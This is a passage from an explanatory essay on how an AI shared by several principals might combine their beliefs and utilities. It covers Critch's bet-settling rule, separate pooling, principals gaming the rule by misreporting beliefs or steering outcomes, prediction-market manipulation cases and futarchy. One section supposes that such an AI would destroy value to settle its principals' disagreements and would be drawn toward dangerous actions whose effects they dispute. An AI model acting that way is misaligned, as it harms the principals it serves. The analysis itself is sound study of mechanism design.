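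Brunnermeier and his co-authors also offer a version with fixed weights, in which one policy is better than another if its expected weighted sum is higher under every reasonable belief. With equal weights, the even split scores 20 and the bet scores 15 under every belief.

### Pooling beliefs and utilities separately

An AI needs a rule that ranks all its options, and the no-betting and unanimity tests leave many pairs unranked. Gilboa and colleagues derived a complete rule in 2004 by weakening the Pareto condition. They call an alternative a lottery if everyone agrees on the probability of each of its outcomes. Their weaker condition requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, but lets it depart from their shared preferences when they disagree about the probabilities.

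If the members and the group all maximize expected utility, this condition holds if and only if:

- the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, and
- the group's probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1.

The first part is Harsanyi's theorem. For the second, suppose everyone gives some event a probability of one half. They are all indifferent between getting a prize if it happens and getting the same prize if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues extend this argument to show that the group's probability for any event is a linear function of its members' probabilities. As in Harsanyi's theorem, a further condition is needed to make the weights positive.

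The two sets of weights are independent, so Alice's forecasts could count for 80% of the AI's beliefs while her utility and Bob's counted equally. With equal weights on utilities, the robot halves the cake and declines the bet, whatever probability it gives to red.

Under separate pooling, the AI can still learn who forecasts well, without giving the better forecaster more priority. It can average the principals' priors at the start and update that average by Bayes' rule. After an attack by email, the two firms' shared security system would rely more on firm A's forecasts, as it did under Critch's rule, but it would give firm A's wishes no more weight than before.

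With equal weights, separate pooling rejects the duel because the two utilities add up to −4 whoever wins. The result depends on the weights. If the first man's utility had a weight of 0.9 and the group were certain he would win, the duel would score $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the two men's agreement does not justify the duel, not that a duel is always wrong.

### The case for honouring the bet

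*Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs* (Crès and Tvede, 2018) summarizes three objections the economist Darrell Duffie raised to restricting trades of this kind. He saw no compelling philosophical reason to forbid speculation between consenting adults, and no ethical basis for treating beliefs differently from tastes, since both are part of a person's preferences. He also argued that an observer can't tell beliefs from tastes. If Alice is 90% sure of red, she makes the same choices as she would if she thought both colours equally likely but enjoyed red cake nine times as much as green. If Bob enjoyed green cake that much more than red, nobody would object to giving each of them their favourite.

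That last objection matters less if the principals can explain themselves. As Gilboa and colleagues point out, people argue about probabilities and revise them when they learn something new, but rarely argue this way about taste. The first objection is harder to answer when Alice and Bob are betting with their own cake than when a principal acts for other people. Gilboa and colleagues make this point about pension funds, and it applies equally to a government that stakes its citizens' share of an AI on its own forecast.

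Refusing to honour such bets can also prevent an agreement that everyone needs. Suppose that if the talks fail, Alice and Bob will fight over the cake. The winner will get all of it, and each will lose 2 units of utility. If each is 90% sure of winning, each values the fight at $27 - 2 = 25$ and will refuse an even split, which is worth only 20. Both will accept the bet on the colour, which they value at 27. If each in fact has an even chance of winning either contest, the bet is worth 15 to each and the fight 13. The bet also passes the no-betting test when the alternative is a fight, because both would prefer it to the fight if they both believed the odds were even. An even split would be better still, but neither would agree to it. This seems the best argument for shifting weights when two overconfident states are on the brink of an arms race.

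A ban on bets can also hurt whoever is right. If 90% of cakes really are red, Alice gives up 7 units of expected utility by accepting an even split. Blume and colleagues prove that when people with smooth utilities disagree and each receives something, a division that is efficient by their own beliefs is never efficient under any single true set of probabilities. Some other division would therefore be better, but which one depends on the true probabilities. In their example, two people with logarithmic utility disagree about which of two states will occur, and one gives the first state a probability of 60% while the other gives it 40%. An even split is better for both than their bet only if the true probability of that state is between about 45% and 55%. Whoever imposes the split has to claim some knowledge of the true probability or argue that the split is fairer.

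Crès and Tvede make a different argument, that no consistent regulator could forbid these bets. They propose three conditions:

1. The regulator approves any voluntary trade among people who share the same beliefs.
2. If it approves several separate trades, each among people with the same beliefs, it also approves them when they are submitted together.
3. If it approves two unrelated trades submitted together, it also approves either of them alone.

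The only policy that satisfies all three is to approve every voluntary trade. Their proof uses four people and two states:

| | Probability of state 1 | Starts with (state 1, state 2) | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2/3 | $1, $1 | $2, $0 |
| Bill | 1/3 | $1, $1 | $0, $2 |
| Cai | 2/3 | $2, $0.10 | $1, $1.10 |
| Djal | 1/3 | $0.10, $2 | $1.10, $1 |

Ann and Bill are indifferent to risk, while Cai and Djal are risk-averse and badly need insurance. Ann can insure Cai, who shares her beliefs, and Bill can insure Djal, who shares his. The regulator approves both trades by the first condition and their combination by the second. But the same combination results if Ann trades with Bill and Cai trades with Djal. By the third condition, the regulator must then approve Ann and Bill's trade alone, and that trade is a pure bet.

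The no-betting and unanimity tests both violate the second condition. They reject the combined trade because Ann gains only if state 1 is more likely than not and Bill gains only if it is less likely, even though they aren't betting against each other. This is a fault in the tests, and the third condition looks like the better one to drop. Ann and Bill take on risk that somebody else needs to get rid of while Cai and Djal are present, but the same positions insure nobody once Cai and Djal leave. A regulator could therefore approve any trade that it can divide into sound ones and still reject Ann and Bill's bet without contradicting itself.

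### Critch's reservations

In a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Critch said that he uses his theorem to describe what Pareto-optimal agreements look like. He does not recommend it as a rule for AI, and he expects many bad outcomes from the process it describes. He called the theorem partly a negative result. Asked how the work could do harm, he imagined someone putting the formula into practice. Everyone would be excited to sign because the agreement would look excellent by their own beliefs, but those with false beliefs would end up badly hurt.

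He illustrated the problem with the interview itself. Suppose Critch cares about privacy and assumes that the recording software is safe, while Filan knows that the company behind it abuses its users' data. Both agree to go ahead only because Critch is mistaken. An AI with shifting weights would settle a small bet like this at every step.

Critch nevertheless worries about what happens if people can't agree. An inefficient plan is more likely to give someone less than their fallback and lead them to walk away, and if states fight over AI as they have over oil, people could die. He therefore sees a trade-off between cooperation, which the bets encourage, and fairness to those who turn out to be wrong. He would add fairness as a constraint to Harsanyi's rule as well, but said he didn't yet know the right balance.

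Filan replied that people already tolerate institutions that reward better information, such as the stock market. Critch agreed that markets encourage people to predict well, but objected that they direct large amounts of resources to people backed by powerful institutions. He cited the Occupy Wall Street protests as evidence that many people do not accept this. Filan pointed out that an ordinary investor can buy the whole market through an index fund. However, a principal whose AI keeps settling bets has no equivalent protection unless the agreement includes one.

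Critch's preferred remedy is for the principals to share information before and during the agreement. He said an AI should generally leave people's preferences alone, but people can improve one another's beliefs. In his experience, enough discussion usually shows that a seemingly persistent disagreement involves a misunderstanding or a difference in information. If Alice and Bob compared notes and each became only 60% confident, they would both prefer an even split to the bet, so no spurious agreement would arise. Critch would let a better-informed institution charge a little for its information. Filan objected that sharing information takes effort, since much of what people know is hard to put into words.

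Sharing information also matters for separate pooling. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) criticizes the restricted Pareto condition of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler because it can force a group to follow a preference that all its members would drop if they pooled their private information. The paper argues that a planner who knew the members' beliefs well enough to apply the condition would already know enough to pool that information.

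Averaging can be badly wrong in such cases. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, note that people fail to see that two weak signs of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it. Suppose the two firms with a shared security system both start with a 1% probability of an intruder. Each then finds an independent clue that raises its own estimate to 10%. Together, the clues raise the probability to about 55%. A system that averages the firms' forecasts would use 10%. A system that follows Critch's rule would in effect use 10% too, because it evaluates each firm's expected utility using only that firm's beliefs. If the firms share their clues first, both will put the probability at about 55%, and either rule will use the right figure.

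## Misreported beliefs and steered observations

Critch's rule calculates the weights from what the principals claim to believe, and the cake bet shows that they can cheat. An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues saw the use of claimed beliefs as a strength that "eliminates the problem of cheating", because principals gain weight by supplying a model that explains the observations well.

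### A profitable lie

Suppose Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5. Bob is 90% sure of green and says so. Alice is 90% sure of red but tells the robot that she thinks both colours are equally likely. When the robot sees the colour, it multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal reported for that colour.

| Alice's report | Cake | Alice's product | Bob's product | Alice's new weight | Robot's choice |
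|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% red (true) | Red | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.90 | All to Alice |
| 90% red (true) | Green | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 | All to Bob |
| 50% red (false) | Red | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.83 | All to Alice |
| 50% red (false) | Green | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.36 | Half each |

If Alice reports honestly, her weight after a red cake is 0.9, but any weight above two thirds would get her the whole cake. By understating the chance of red, she keeps her weight after a red cake above two thirds and raises her weight after a green one above the one third she needs to get half. By her true beliefs, she now expects $0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 20 = 29$, up from 27. Bob, by his beliefs, expects 18, down from 27. Any reported chance of red between 20% and 55% would have the same effect, so Alice needs only a rough idea of what Bob believes.

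The outcome of the lie is still Pareto efficient, since (29, 18) is a corner of the true frontier. Honest reports would also lead there if Alice started with a weight above 9/11, so lying gets her what she would otherwise have had to win in the bargaining.

Bob can do the same. The table shows what each expects, by their own true beliefs, with Alice's figure first.

| | Bob reports 90% green | Bob reports 50% |
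|---|---|---|
| Alice reports 90% red | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice reports 50% | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

If these are the only reports available, each principal does better by lying, whatever the other does. Both then lie, the weights never change, and the robot splits every cake in half. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it eliminates the bet that made the rule attractive.

The reviewer's argument is stronger when the AI makes many similar observations. Suppose the robot divides a cake every day and 90% of the cakes are red. After ten cakes, a principal who keeps reporting 50% has about 1/40 of the weight, relative to the other principals, that she would have had by reporting honestly. Principals are therefore most tempted to lie about events that happen only once.

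### When honesty pays

A scoring rule scores a forecaster based on the forecast and what then happens. By the standard definition (Wu, 2025), it is proper if a forecaster who maximizes the expected score has an incentive to report their true prediction. The logarithmic rule, whose score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is proper. Critch's rule behaves the same way under some conditions.

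Suppose the robot can cut the cake anywhere, and Alice and Bob each value a share $x$ at $\ln x$. Alice starts with weight $w$ and reports a probability $r$ of red, while Bob reports $b$. Her share of a red cake is her new weight,

$$\frac{wr}{wr + (1-w)b}.$$

If $w$ is tiny, the denominator hardly depends on her report, so the logarithm of her share is roughly $\ln r$ plus a constant. The same holds for green. If her true probability is $p$, she therefore chooses $r$ to maximize

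$$p\ln r + (1-p)\ln(1-r),$$

which is her expected score under the logarithmic rule. The best report is $r = p$.

If $w$ is larger, her report also raises the denominator, so she does better by reporting less, like a buyer whose demand is large enough to push up the price. With the beliefs of the cake bet, her best report is $(0.9 + 0.1w)/(1+w)$. The last column gives her gain from lying as the amount of extra cake, whatever its colour, that she would value equally.

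| Alice's starting weight | Her best report (truth: 90%) | Gain over honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 7% more cake |
| 0.1 | 83% | 1.5% more cake |
| 0.01 | 89% | 0.03% more cake |

An AI with millions of users could come close to meeting these conditions, but an AI shared by two states could not. Small principals who coordinate their reports count as one large principal.

Logarithmic utility is essential too. If Alice and Bob value a share at $\sqrt{x}$ and Alice has very little weight, her payoff rises linearly with the probability she reports, so she should claim to be certain of red. If they are more cautious than the logarithm implies and value a share at $-1/x$, she should report about 68%. To work out what she believes, the AI would have to know her attitude to risk, which she can also misreport.

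Even a proper scoring rule makes only short-sighted forecasters honest. Ban (2018) notes in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* that forecasters who care about later effects may deceive others or withhold information. Principals who will share an AI for years have good reason to care about later effects.

### Why checking beliefs alone is not enough

Critch's rule multiplies Alice's probability of each colour by her utility from what she gets, so a false utility can have the same effect as a false probability. Suppose Alice honestly reports 90% for red, but claims to value red cake at five ninths of its usual value to her and green cake at five times its usual value. Every product, and so every decision, is then the same as if she had reported 50%. As Duffie's objection implies, her choices among bets on cake would not reveal the lie.

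*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis (2012)* treats the elicitation of preferences and of probabilities as one problem. The cake bet shows the connection with convexity. Each possible report gives Alice a payoff that is a straight line when plotted against her true probability of red. Honesty is always best only if the honest report always gives the highest line, and the highest of several straight lines forms a convex curve, which cannot drop suddenly in the middle. Under Critch's rule, Alice's payoff from honesty drops from 25.5 to 16.5 as her true probability passes 55%, because a green cake then goes entirely to Bob.

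Changing the formula would not remove the conflict. Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1972 that no general rule for exchange between two people can be efficient, leave both at least as well off as before, and always make honesty each person's best strategy. A bet on the cake's colour is such an exchange, because one person gives up their share of a red cake for the other's share of a green one.

An outside expert who cares only about being paid is easier to keep honest than an AI's principals, who care about the decision itself. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies which payments lead such an expert to reveal both the best action and an honest forecast of its result.

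### Making a prediction come true

Alice could also dye the cake red. The honest bet is worth 27 to her, and a cake that is certain to be red is worth 30, so the dye is worth 3. If she were only 70% confident, the bet would be worth 21 and the dye 9. A principal therefore gains more from forcing a prediction to come true when they are less confident in it.

In the shared security system, firm A thought an email attack was more likely than firm B did. If firm A leaves its email undefended and the attack comes that way, its weight rises even though it caused the event it predicted. The gain is larger for rare events. The principal whose weight would jump from 1% to 91% after a disaster that nobody else expected would have a strong motive to cause it.

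Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that forecasters may be able to change an outcome through the forecast alone. A forecast of high inflation, for example, can make people rush to buy goods, which causes inflation. Chan models the true probability as depending on the forecast and finds that proper scoring rules can then reward experts for manipulating the world.

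*Joint Scoring Rules (2024)* proposes making several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, so that none gains just because the world becomes easier to predict. Critch's rule already works partly this way, because only the ratio of the likelihoods matters. If Bob expects Alice to dye the cake, he will predict red as well, and a red cake will hardly change the weights. But he has to include this possibility in his prior before the AI starts, so a principal gains from steering when the others fail to foresee it.

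### An AI that pays to settle bets

The AI has its own reason to seek some observations. In the hidden-coin construction, it acts as if it does not know whose beliefs and utility are right. The cake's colour is evidence about the coin, so it is useful to the AI even though neither Alice nor Bob, acting alone, would need it. At equal weights, the AI scores 20 if it divides the cake without looking and 27 if it looks first, so it would look even if the delay made the cake stale and lowered Alice's and Bob's utility by 6 units each.

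Both principals would approve of this at the start. But if the colours are equally likely, the bet and the delay together leave each with only 9 on average, instead of the 20 they would have got by halving the cake without seeing the colour.

With a divisible cake and logarithmic utility, the value of an observation is the amount by which it is expected to reduce the entropy of the weights, $H = -\sum_i w_i \ln w_i$, which measures uncertainty about the coin. If Alice and Bob are each 90% confident, the robot would throw away up to 31% of the cake to learn its colour. If they are each 60% confident, it would throw away up to about 2%.

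An AI built this way might therefore run an expensive test because its principals disagree about the result, even if the result has no bearing on their plans. It could not settle the bet for Alice by painting the cake red, because the likelihoods take the AI's own actions as given. If both principals know that the paint works, both predict red and the weights stay the same. The AI does have an incentive to take actions whose effects the principals disagree about, and some of those actions may be dangerous.

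### Forecasting rewards that do not encourage harm

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, study the problem for a client who wants forecasts from people who can affect the outcome. For example, a market on whether a product will launch on time could tempt an employee to sabotage the launch. They characterize all the proper scoring rules under which a forecaster never gains from an action that harms the client.

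For example, suppose an expert reports a probability $r$ that an attack will happen. The ordinary quadratic rule gives a score of $1-r^2$ if there is no attack and $1-(1-r)^2$ if there is one. An honest expert who puts the chance at 10% expects to score 0.91, but could score 1 by arranging the attack and predicting it with certainty. If the rule also subtracts one point whenever an attack happens, an honest report still gives the highest expected score, because the deduction doesn't depend on the report. The expert now expects 0.81 from an honest 10% forecast and would get 0 by arranging the attack.

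Shi and colleagues prove that with $n$ forecasters, a mechanism with this kind of protection costs the client on the order of $n$ times as much in the worst case as one without it. Roughly, this is because any forecaster might cause the harm, so each one needs a payment to lose if they do.

An AI's principals cannot use priority weights for these deductions. If an attack reduces everyone's weight by the same factor, rescaling the weights restores them exactly. The principals would need to stake something else, such as money, and the deposits would have to be large enough to outweigh any gain in control over the AI.

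### Evidence from prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. Many economists expected that attempts to distort these prices would fail quickly, because other traders would profit by correcting them. In laboratory markets, traders anticipated biased orders and discounted them. When the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen racehorses and then cancelled them, the effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes.

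Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger test on Manifold, a site whose play money users could turn into charitable donations. In each of 817 markets, they randomly raised the price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 points or left it alone. The price gap between the raised and lowered groups began at about 10 points.

| Time after the bets | Remaining gap |
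|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Markets were harder to move if they had more traders, more activity or a matching question on another forecasting site. This fits Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation that traders partly learn from the price and rely on it less if they have another source of information. A follow-up with a currency redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results.

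These were small markets, with 27 traders on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost more than about $2 to move. The result is therefore weak evidence about markets with millions of dollars at stake. It is more relevant to a few principals who revise their beliefs after hearing one another's, because a modest and plausible false report could mislead the others for months. Trading volume is also an unreliable guide to safety. In *Polymarket paid influencers to fake winning bets*, Sims cites a Columbia University study which found that about a quarter of the volume on Polymarket, a large betting site, was probably wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or with partners to make the market look active.

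A trader who pushes a market's price away from the truth loses money once the truth comes out, but a trader who changes the outcome makes money. The clearest evidence of the second comes from Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, which launched in February 2026 and pays out if Bitcoin rises over a five-minute window. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) found that after the launch, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. Part of the resulting price movement reversed within another ten seconds, as expected if the trades reflected no real news.

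Dai and colleagues classified the tenth of windows with the most unusual last-second trading as manipulated. A side with a 90–100% chance of winning just before the close lost 1% of the time in ordinary windows, but 34% of the time in manipulated windows where the trading went against it. They identified 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, that together made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows over two months and broke even in the rest. They chose these accounts by their profits, not by direct evidence of intent, so the total is less certain than the pattern of trading.

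In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on a 60-second average price. The unusual trading largely disappeared, and late pushes against the favoured side no longer won more often than normal. A group of 921 accounts made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after. Some decline was likely because the accounts had been selected for their profits, but not one this large.

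Bets on the weather led to suspicions of a cruder method, tampering with a sensor. According to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes on the evening of 15 April 2026, nine days after a similar jump. Bets on those two days totalled about $1.4 million, with each day's amount more than double the usual. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports winning bets of $14,000 and $20,000. France's weather service filed a complaint for tampering, though investigators had not confirmed the cause. Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport. The original sensor's readings also help keep flights safe, so any tampering would have put others at risk for a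 fairly small prize.

People can also interfere with whoever decides the result. Holders of UMA tokens vote on disputed bets, and *The Oracle Is Not Enough (2026)* cites a March 2025 case in which Polymarket accused a large holder of hijacking a settlement. It also cites a dispute that July over whether Volodymyr Zelensky had worn a suit. The Straits Times mentions an Israeli journalist who said that bettors had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes. An AI that updates its weights based on news reports would give its principals the same motive to pressure journalists.

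### Defences and what they cost

Critch's preferred remedy, sharing information first, would help if it left Alice and Bob only 60% confident, because Alice could then get no more than an even split by lying. But the sharing must also be honest. If Alice has secretly seen that the cake is red, she gets all of it by keeping quiet and only half by proving it to Bob before they sign, so she loses 10 units by telling him. Critch agreed with Filan that an AI that rewarded people for what they knew would encourage insider trading or fooling others, and would not be stable. Critch and Russell recommend studying bargaining between partly transparent parties, since people and institutions can sometimes detect one another's intentions. To the extent that sharing works, the principals give up the bets and the advantage of knowing more than the others.

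The AI could instead update the weights only on events that no principal controls. This removes the motive to steer observations but not the motive to lie, since Alice gained by misreporting her belief about a colour she couldn't change. It also excludes many of the disagreements that matter most. For example, two states are likely to disagree about whether one of them will break a treaty, and each partly controls whether that happens.

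Events beyond anyone's control still need reliable measurement. In August 2026, the betting site Kalshi arranged to settle some weather bets with data from The Weather Company. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, describes the weather as something people have very little control over, but people can tamper with the thermometers that measure it. Some natural events are also open to manipulation. Paddison (2026), in *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets*, reports experts' warnings about bets on wildfires, which a single person can start.

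Capping how far the weights can move reduces both temptations. The table compares the full cake bet with the earlier version that guarantees the loser 15 units.

| | Full bet | Capped bet |
|---|---|---|
| Each expects if both are honest | 27 | 21.75 |
| Alice's gain from reporting 50% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Alice's gain from making the cake red | 3 | 0.75 |

Both gains fall by three quarters, but so does the advantage of an honest bet over halving every cake. Basing the weights on many observations, as with Polymarket's average price, would also reduce the gain from distorting any single one, but the AI would then respond more slowly to an event that really showed who was right.

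Audits can deter cheating. Alice's lie gains her 2 units, so if an audit has a 10% chance of catching her, the penalty must exceed 20 units, the value of half a cake. Tampering leaves physical evidence, as it did with the airport sensor, but an auditor has to compare Alice's report with her private messages or other decisions to show that she never believed the 50% she reported. These checks reduce the principals' privacy and risk punishing someone who honestly changed their mind. Auditors would also have to check Alice's stated tastes, because she could hide the same lie there.

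Principals could also leave the weights alone and pay money for accurate forecasts. A proper scoring rule then rewards honesty regardless of a principal's weight, as long as the forecaster cares more about the payment than about the decision. Two people sharing a cake may be able to meet this condition, but two states disputing control of a powerful AI are unlikely to find a large enough payment.

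## Futarchy and the separation of values from beliefs

Principals who pay for forecasts still need a way to turn them into decisions. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed one for national governments in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000) and named it **futarchy**. Citizens vote on a measure of success, and the government adopts the policies that betting markets predict would do best by that measure. A good forecaster earns money in the markets but gets no extra say over the measure.

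Hanson makes three assumptions: democracies fail largely because they make poor use of available information, speculative markets gather information better than any other known institution, and people can tell afterwards whether a country has done well. To support the second, he cites studies in which betting markets beat national opinion polls on US presidential elections 451 times out of 596, and beat Hewlett-Packard's own forecasts of its printer sales six times out of eight. Those traders were predicting events that somebody would eventually observe, whereas traders under futarchy have to compare two policies when the government will try only one.

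### One decision with prices

Take again the two firms whose shared security system can guard either their email or their servers. Firm A expects 70% of attacks to come by email, and firm B 20%. Under futarchy, they could decide as follows:

1. The firms agree on a measure of success, such as the share of next year's attacks that the system stops.
2. They open two markets. In one, traders buy and sell a contract that pays this share of a dollar if the system guards the email. The contract in the other pays it if the system guards the servers.
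3. When the markets close, the system adopts the option with the higher price.
4. The market refunds all trades on the other option. A year later, the remaining contracts pay out.

Because of the refund, a trader pricing the email contract needs to consider only what would happen if the system guarded the email. If both firms' traders have the same amount to bet, the prices might settle halfway between their estimates.

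| Option | Firm A's estimate | Firm B's estimate | Price | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard email | $0.70 | $0.20 | $0.45 | Refunded |
| Guard servers | $0.30 | $0.80 | $0.55 | Stand |

The system guards the servers. Suppose 60% of the attacks then come by email, so the system stops 40% of them. Firm B's traders paid 55 cents for contracts worth 40 cents, and firm A's traders, who sold them, gain the difference. Firm A's traders have more money to bet the following year. Once they hold more than 60% of the money, the email contract has the higher price and the system switches to guarding email.

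In Hanson's national version, a proposal becomes law only if the price with the policy is clearly above the price without it. He suggests, for example, a gap of at least twice the spread between buying and selling offers for two consecutive weeks. A second market can veto the proposal if traders expect it to reduce welfare as the elected representatives will define it a year later. The veto gives the representatives time to correct mistakes in their measure of welfare.

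### What good forecasters gain

Both firms want to stop attacks, so Critch's rule would lead to much the same decisions. The two schemes differ when the principals want different things. Suppose Alice and Bob choose the equally weighted sum of their utilities as their measure. The robot then halves every cake, whatever the forecast. Alice and Bob can still bet money on the colour. If the cake is red, Alice wins Bob's money, but he keeps his half of the cake.

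Money can move between traders exactly as the priority weights would have moved, as it did in Blume and Easley's simplest market. A trader who keeps forecasting badly would end up with almost nothing left to bet and no influence on prices. By then, an AI following Critch's rule would also ignore what she wanted, while futarchy would count her wishes as much as on the first day. In *Futarchy*, a short statement of the idea, Hanson expects people who overrate their expertise to lose their money and then "shut up", though they can still vote.

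Futarchy protects a principal's interests only as the successful traders understand them. If firm B's traders lose all their money but the firm still believes that only 20% of attacks come by email, it will think that a system guarding email is neglecting its interests. The firm may then want to leave, even though the agreed measure counts every attack on it.

Futarchy resembles the separate pooling of beliefs and utilities, except that outsiders can take part and each forecaster's influence depends on money.

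### Where values and beliefs mix

The economist Tyler Cowen has said he would bet against futarchy because he doubts that values and beliefs can be separated so easily. One reason for doubt is that richer traders can move prices further. Hanson replies that the rich have more influence under every political system, and that in a betting market they lose money if they trade more than their information justifies. A government could also cap how much each person bets.

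But traders lose money only on policies that the government adopts. If wealthy traders keep the price of a good proposal low, the government doesn't adopt it and they never lose money on their mistake. Hanson suggests that the proposal's supporters could test it on a smaller scale, or use the same insight to win other bets. This works for the security system, because the share of attacks it stops at the servers shows how many came by email. It would help less with a proposal unlike anything already in place.

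Traders may also have an interest in the decision itself. Suppose a company that sells email filters will earn $1 million if the system guards the email. It could buy the email contract until the price passes 55 cents, but it would lose money if the contract turned out to be worth less than it paid. It could instead sell the server contract until the price falls below 45 cents. If this led the system to guard the email, the market would refund the server trades and the manipulation would cost the company nothing.

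Other traders have the same protection. Anyone who thinks the server contract is worth 55 cents can buy it for 44, expecting a profit if the trade stands and getting a refund if it is cancelled. Hanson expects traders to do this, and argues that manipulators add noise but cannot bias prices on average. That may be too optimistic for small markets, given how long the distorted prices lasted on Manifold.

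The welfare measure creates further problems. Representatives who want a particular road could define welfare so that it jumps if the road exists, and traders would then have to approve the road. Hanson would let courts strike down such definitions. Beliefs can also affect the vote less obviously. If firm A is convinced that email is the main danger, it might vote for a measure that counts only email attacks. That belief would then determine the decision without anyone having bet on it. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) adds that a handful of people may settle the values built into a decision, even if the members approve it in a routine vote.

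Futarchy does not supply the priority weights either. One of Hanson's suggested measures adds up the square roots of different groups' incomes, and he notes that changing the groups' weights could favour some over others. He also imagines treaties in which each nation gives the other's welfare an agreed weight in its own measure. Two states sharing an AI would still have to bargain over those weights.

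They would also have to observe each other's welfare well enough to settle bets. Nobody can directly observe how much Alice enjoyed her half of the cake, and if the measure relied on her own report, she would have a reason to exaggerate. Some outcomes would leave nobody to pay the winners. Hanson acknowledges that traders have no stake in what happens after a catastrophe that destroys the market, and suggests that the measure include later estimates of how likely such a catastrophe had been.

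### When a conditional price misleads

Even with an undisputed measure and honest traders, an option's market price may not match the expected value of adopting it. Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth 80 or 20, and the alternative is worth 60. Officials will learn the project's value before they decide, and will launch it only if it is worth 80. Trades on the launch are cancelled if it doesn't go ahead, so traders will pay 80 for the contract, even though the project's expected value is 50.

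| | Value |
|---|---|
| Price of the launch contract | 80 |
| Launching now, on average | 50 |
| Choosing the alternative now | 60 |
| Waiting to learn, then choosing | 70 |

Launching at once would be the worst of the three choices, although somebody who saw prices of 80 and 60 might conclude that the government should do it. The price correctly estimates what the project is worth if these officials choose it, but not what it is worth if they launch it regardless. In statistical notation, P(A|B) is the probability of A given that B happens, and P(A|do(B)) is the probability of A if somebody makes B happen.

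Hanson knew about the problem by 2002, when he called it "decision selection bias" in a set of slides, *Conditional Markets*. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, states it more generally. In its example, the choice of US president has no effect on the risk of a nuclear attack, which is 2/7 either way, but the risk still differs when conditioned on who wins the election.

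Hanson's main remedy is to base the decision on the prices at an announced time, or to let the informed officials trade. If the government had to act on the prices before anyone learned more, traders would value the launch at 50 and the government would choose the alternative. If the officials already knew the answer and traded on it, the launch price would move towards 80 or 20, whichever was right.

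In 2025, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that a market can choose the worse option even when its prices determine the decision. In one example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a coin lands heads. After a week, somebody flips the coin with the higher-priced contract, and the market refunds trades on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader may pay more for B. If other traders discover that B always lands tails, its price collapses and she gets her money back. If they discover that it always lands heads, her contract pays $1.

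Dynomight also offers a proof that changing the payouts cannot fix this, as long as the market cancels bets when the final price is too low. Two traders may agree about everything that will happen if their bets stand but disagree about what would happen if the market cancelled them. Under any such payout rule, they have the same incentive to bid, even though their overall estimates differ.

A commenter replied that the argument fails for the trader whose bid pushes coin B into first place. She can't assume that anyone else has inspected the coin, so she should pay only what she thinks it is worth. This seems right if no more information can arrive before the flip. When Bolton Bailey turned the example into a real market, with coin B's nature revealed 24 hours before the close, traders first bid B far above A. By the close, prices reflected the coins' true chances. *Manifold becomes a battleground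 for a long-standing debate* covers the dispute around these experiments.

Dynomight then suggested a version in which the bias can last until the end. Each day, there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and a 1 in 30 chance that everyone learns the nature of coin B. Suppose B has the higher price at first. Half the time the market closes first, and somebody flips B with a 59% chance of heads. Otherwise, traders learn what B is, and somebody flips it only if it always lands heads. The B contract is therefore worth

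$$\frac{0.59}{0.5 + 0.5\times 0.59} \approx 0.74,$$

compared with 0.60 for A. An early close would flip the worse coin. The mistake costs only one percentage point here, but the B contract would still be worth 62 cents if the chance that B always landed heads were only 45%.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that prices are badly biased in both versions and that basing decisions on them would be a mistake. He traced the bias to new information that arrives after traders set prices but before somebody decides. He proposed adding a third option, waiting, whenever a decision is possible. In the project example, traders would value launching now at 50, the alternative at 60 and waiting at 70, so the government would wait.

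This solution works in theory, but it requires more markets, each with enough traders to give a reliable price. Hanson also thinks the bias rarely changes the decision. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he had to construct a worst case in which the bias leads a company to keep a chief executive it should have fired. He and Dynomight now agree about the coins but disagree about how easily real organizations can avoid such situations.

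### Why honest forecasts may require random decisions

Refunds can also reward lying. Othman and Sandholm studied a decision-maker who always takes the action with the highest forecast chance of success. They proved that when several traders deal with an automated market maker under this rule, a trader can always gain by exaggerating. According to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), the result shows that even a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision may profit by causing a worse decision.

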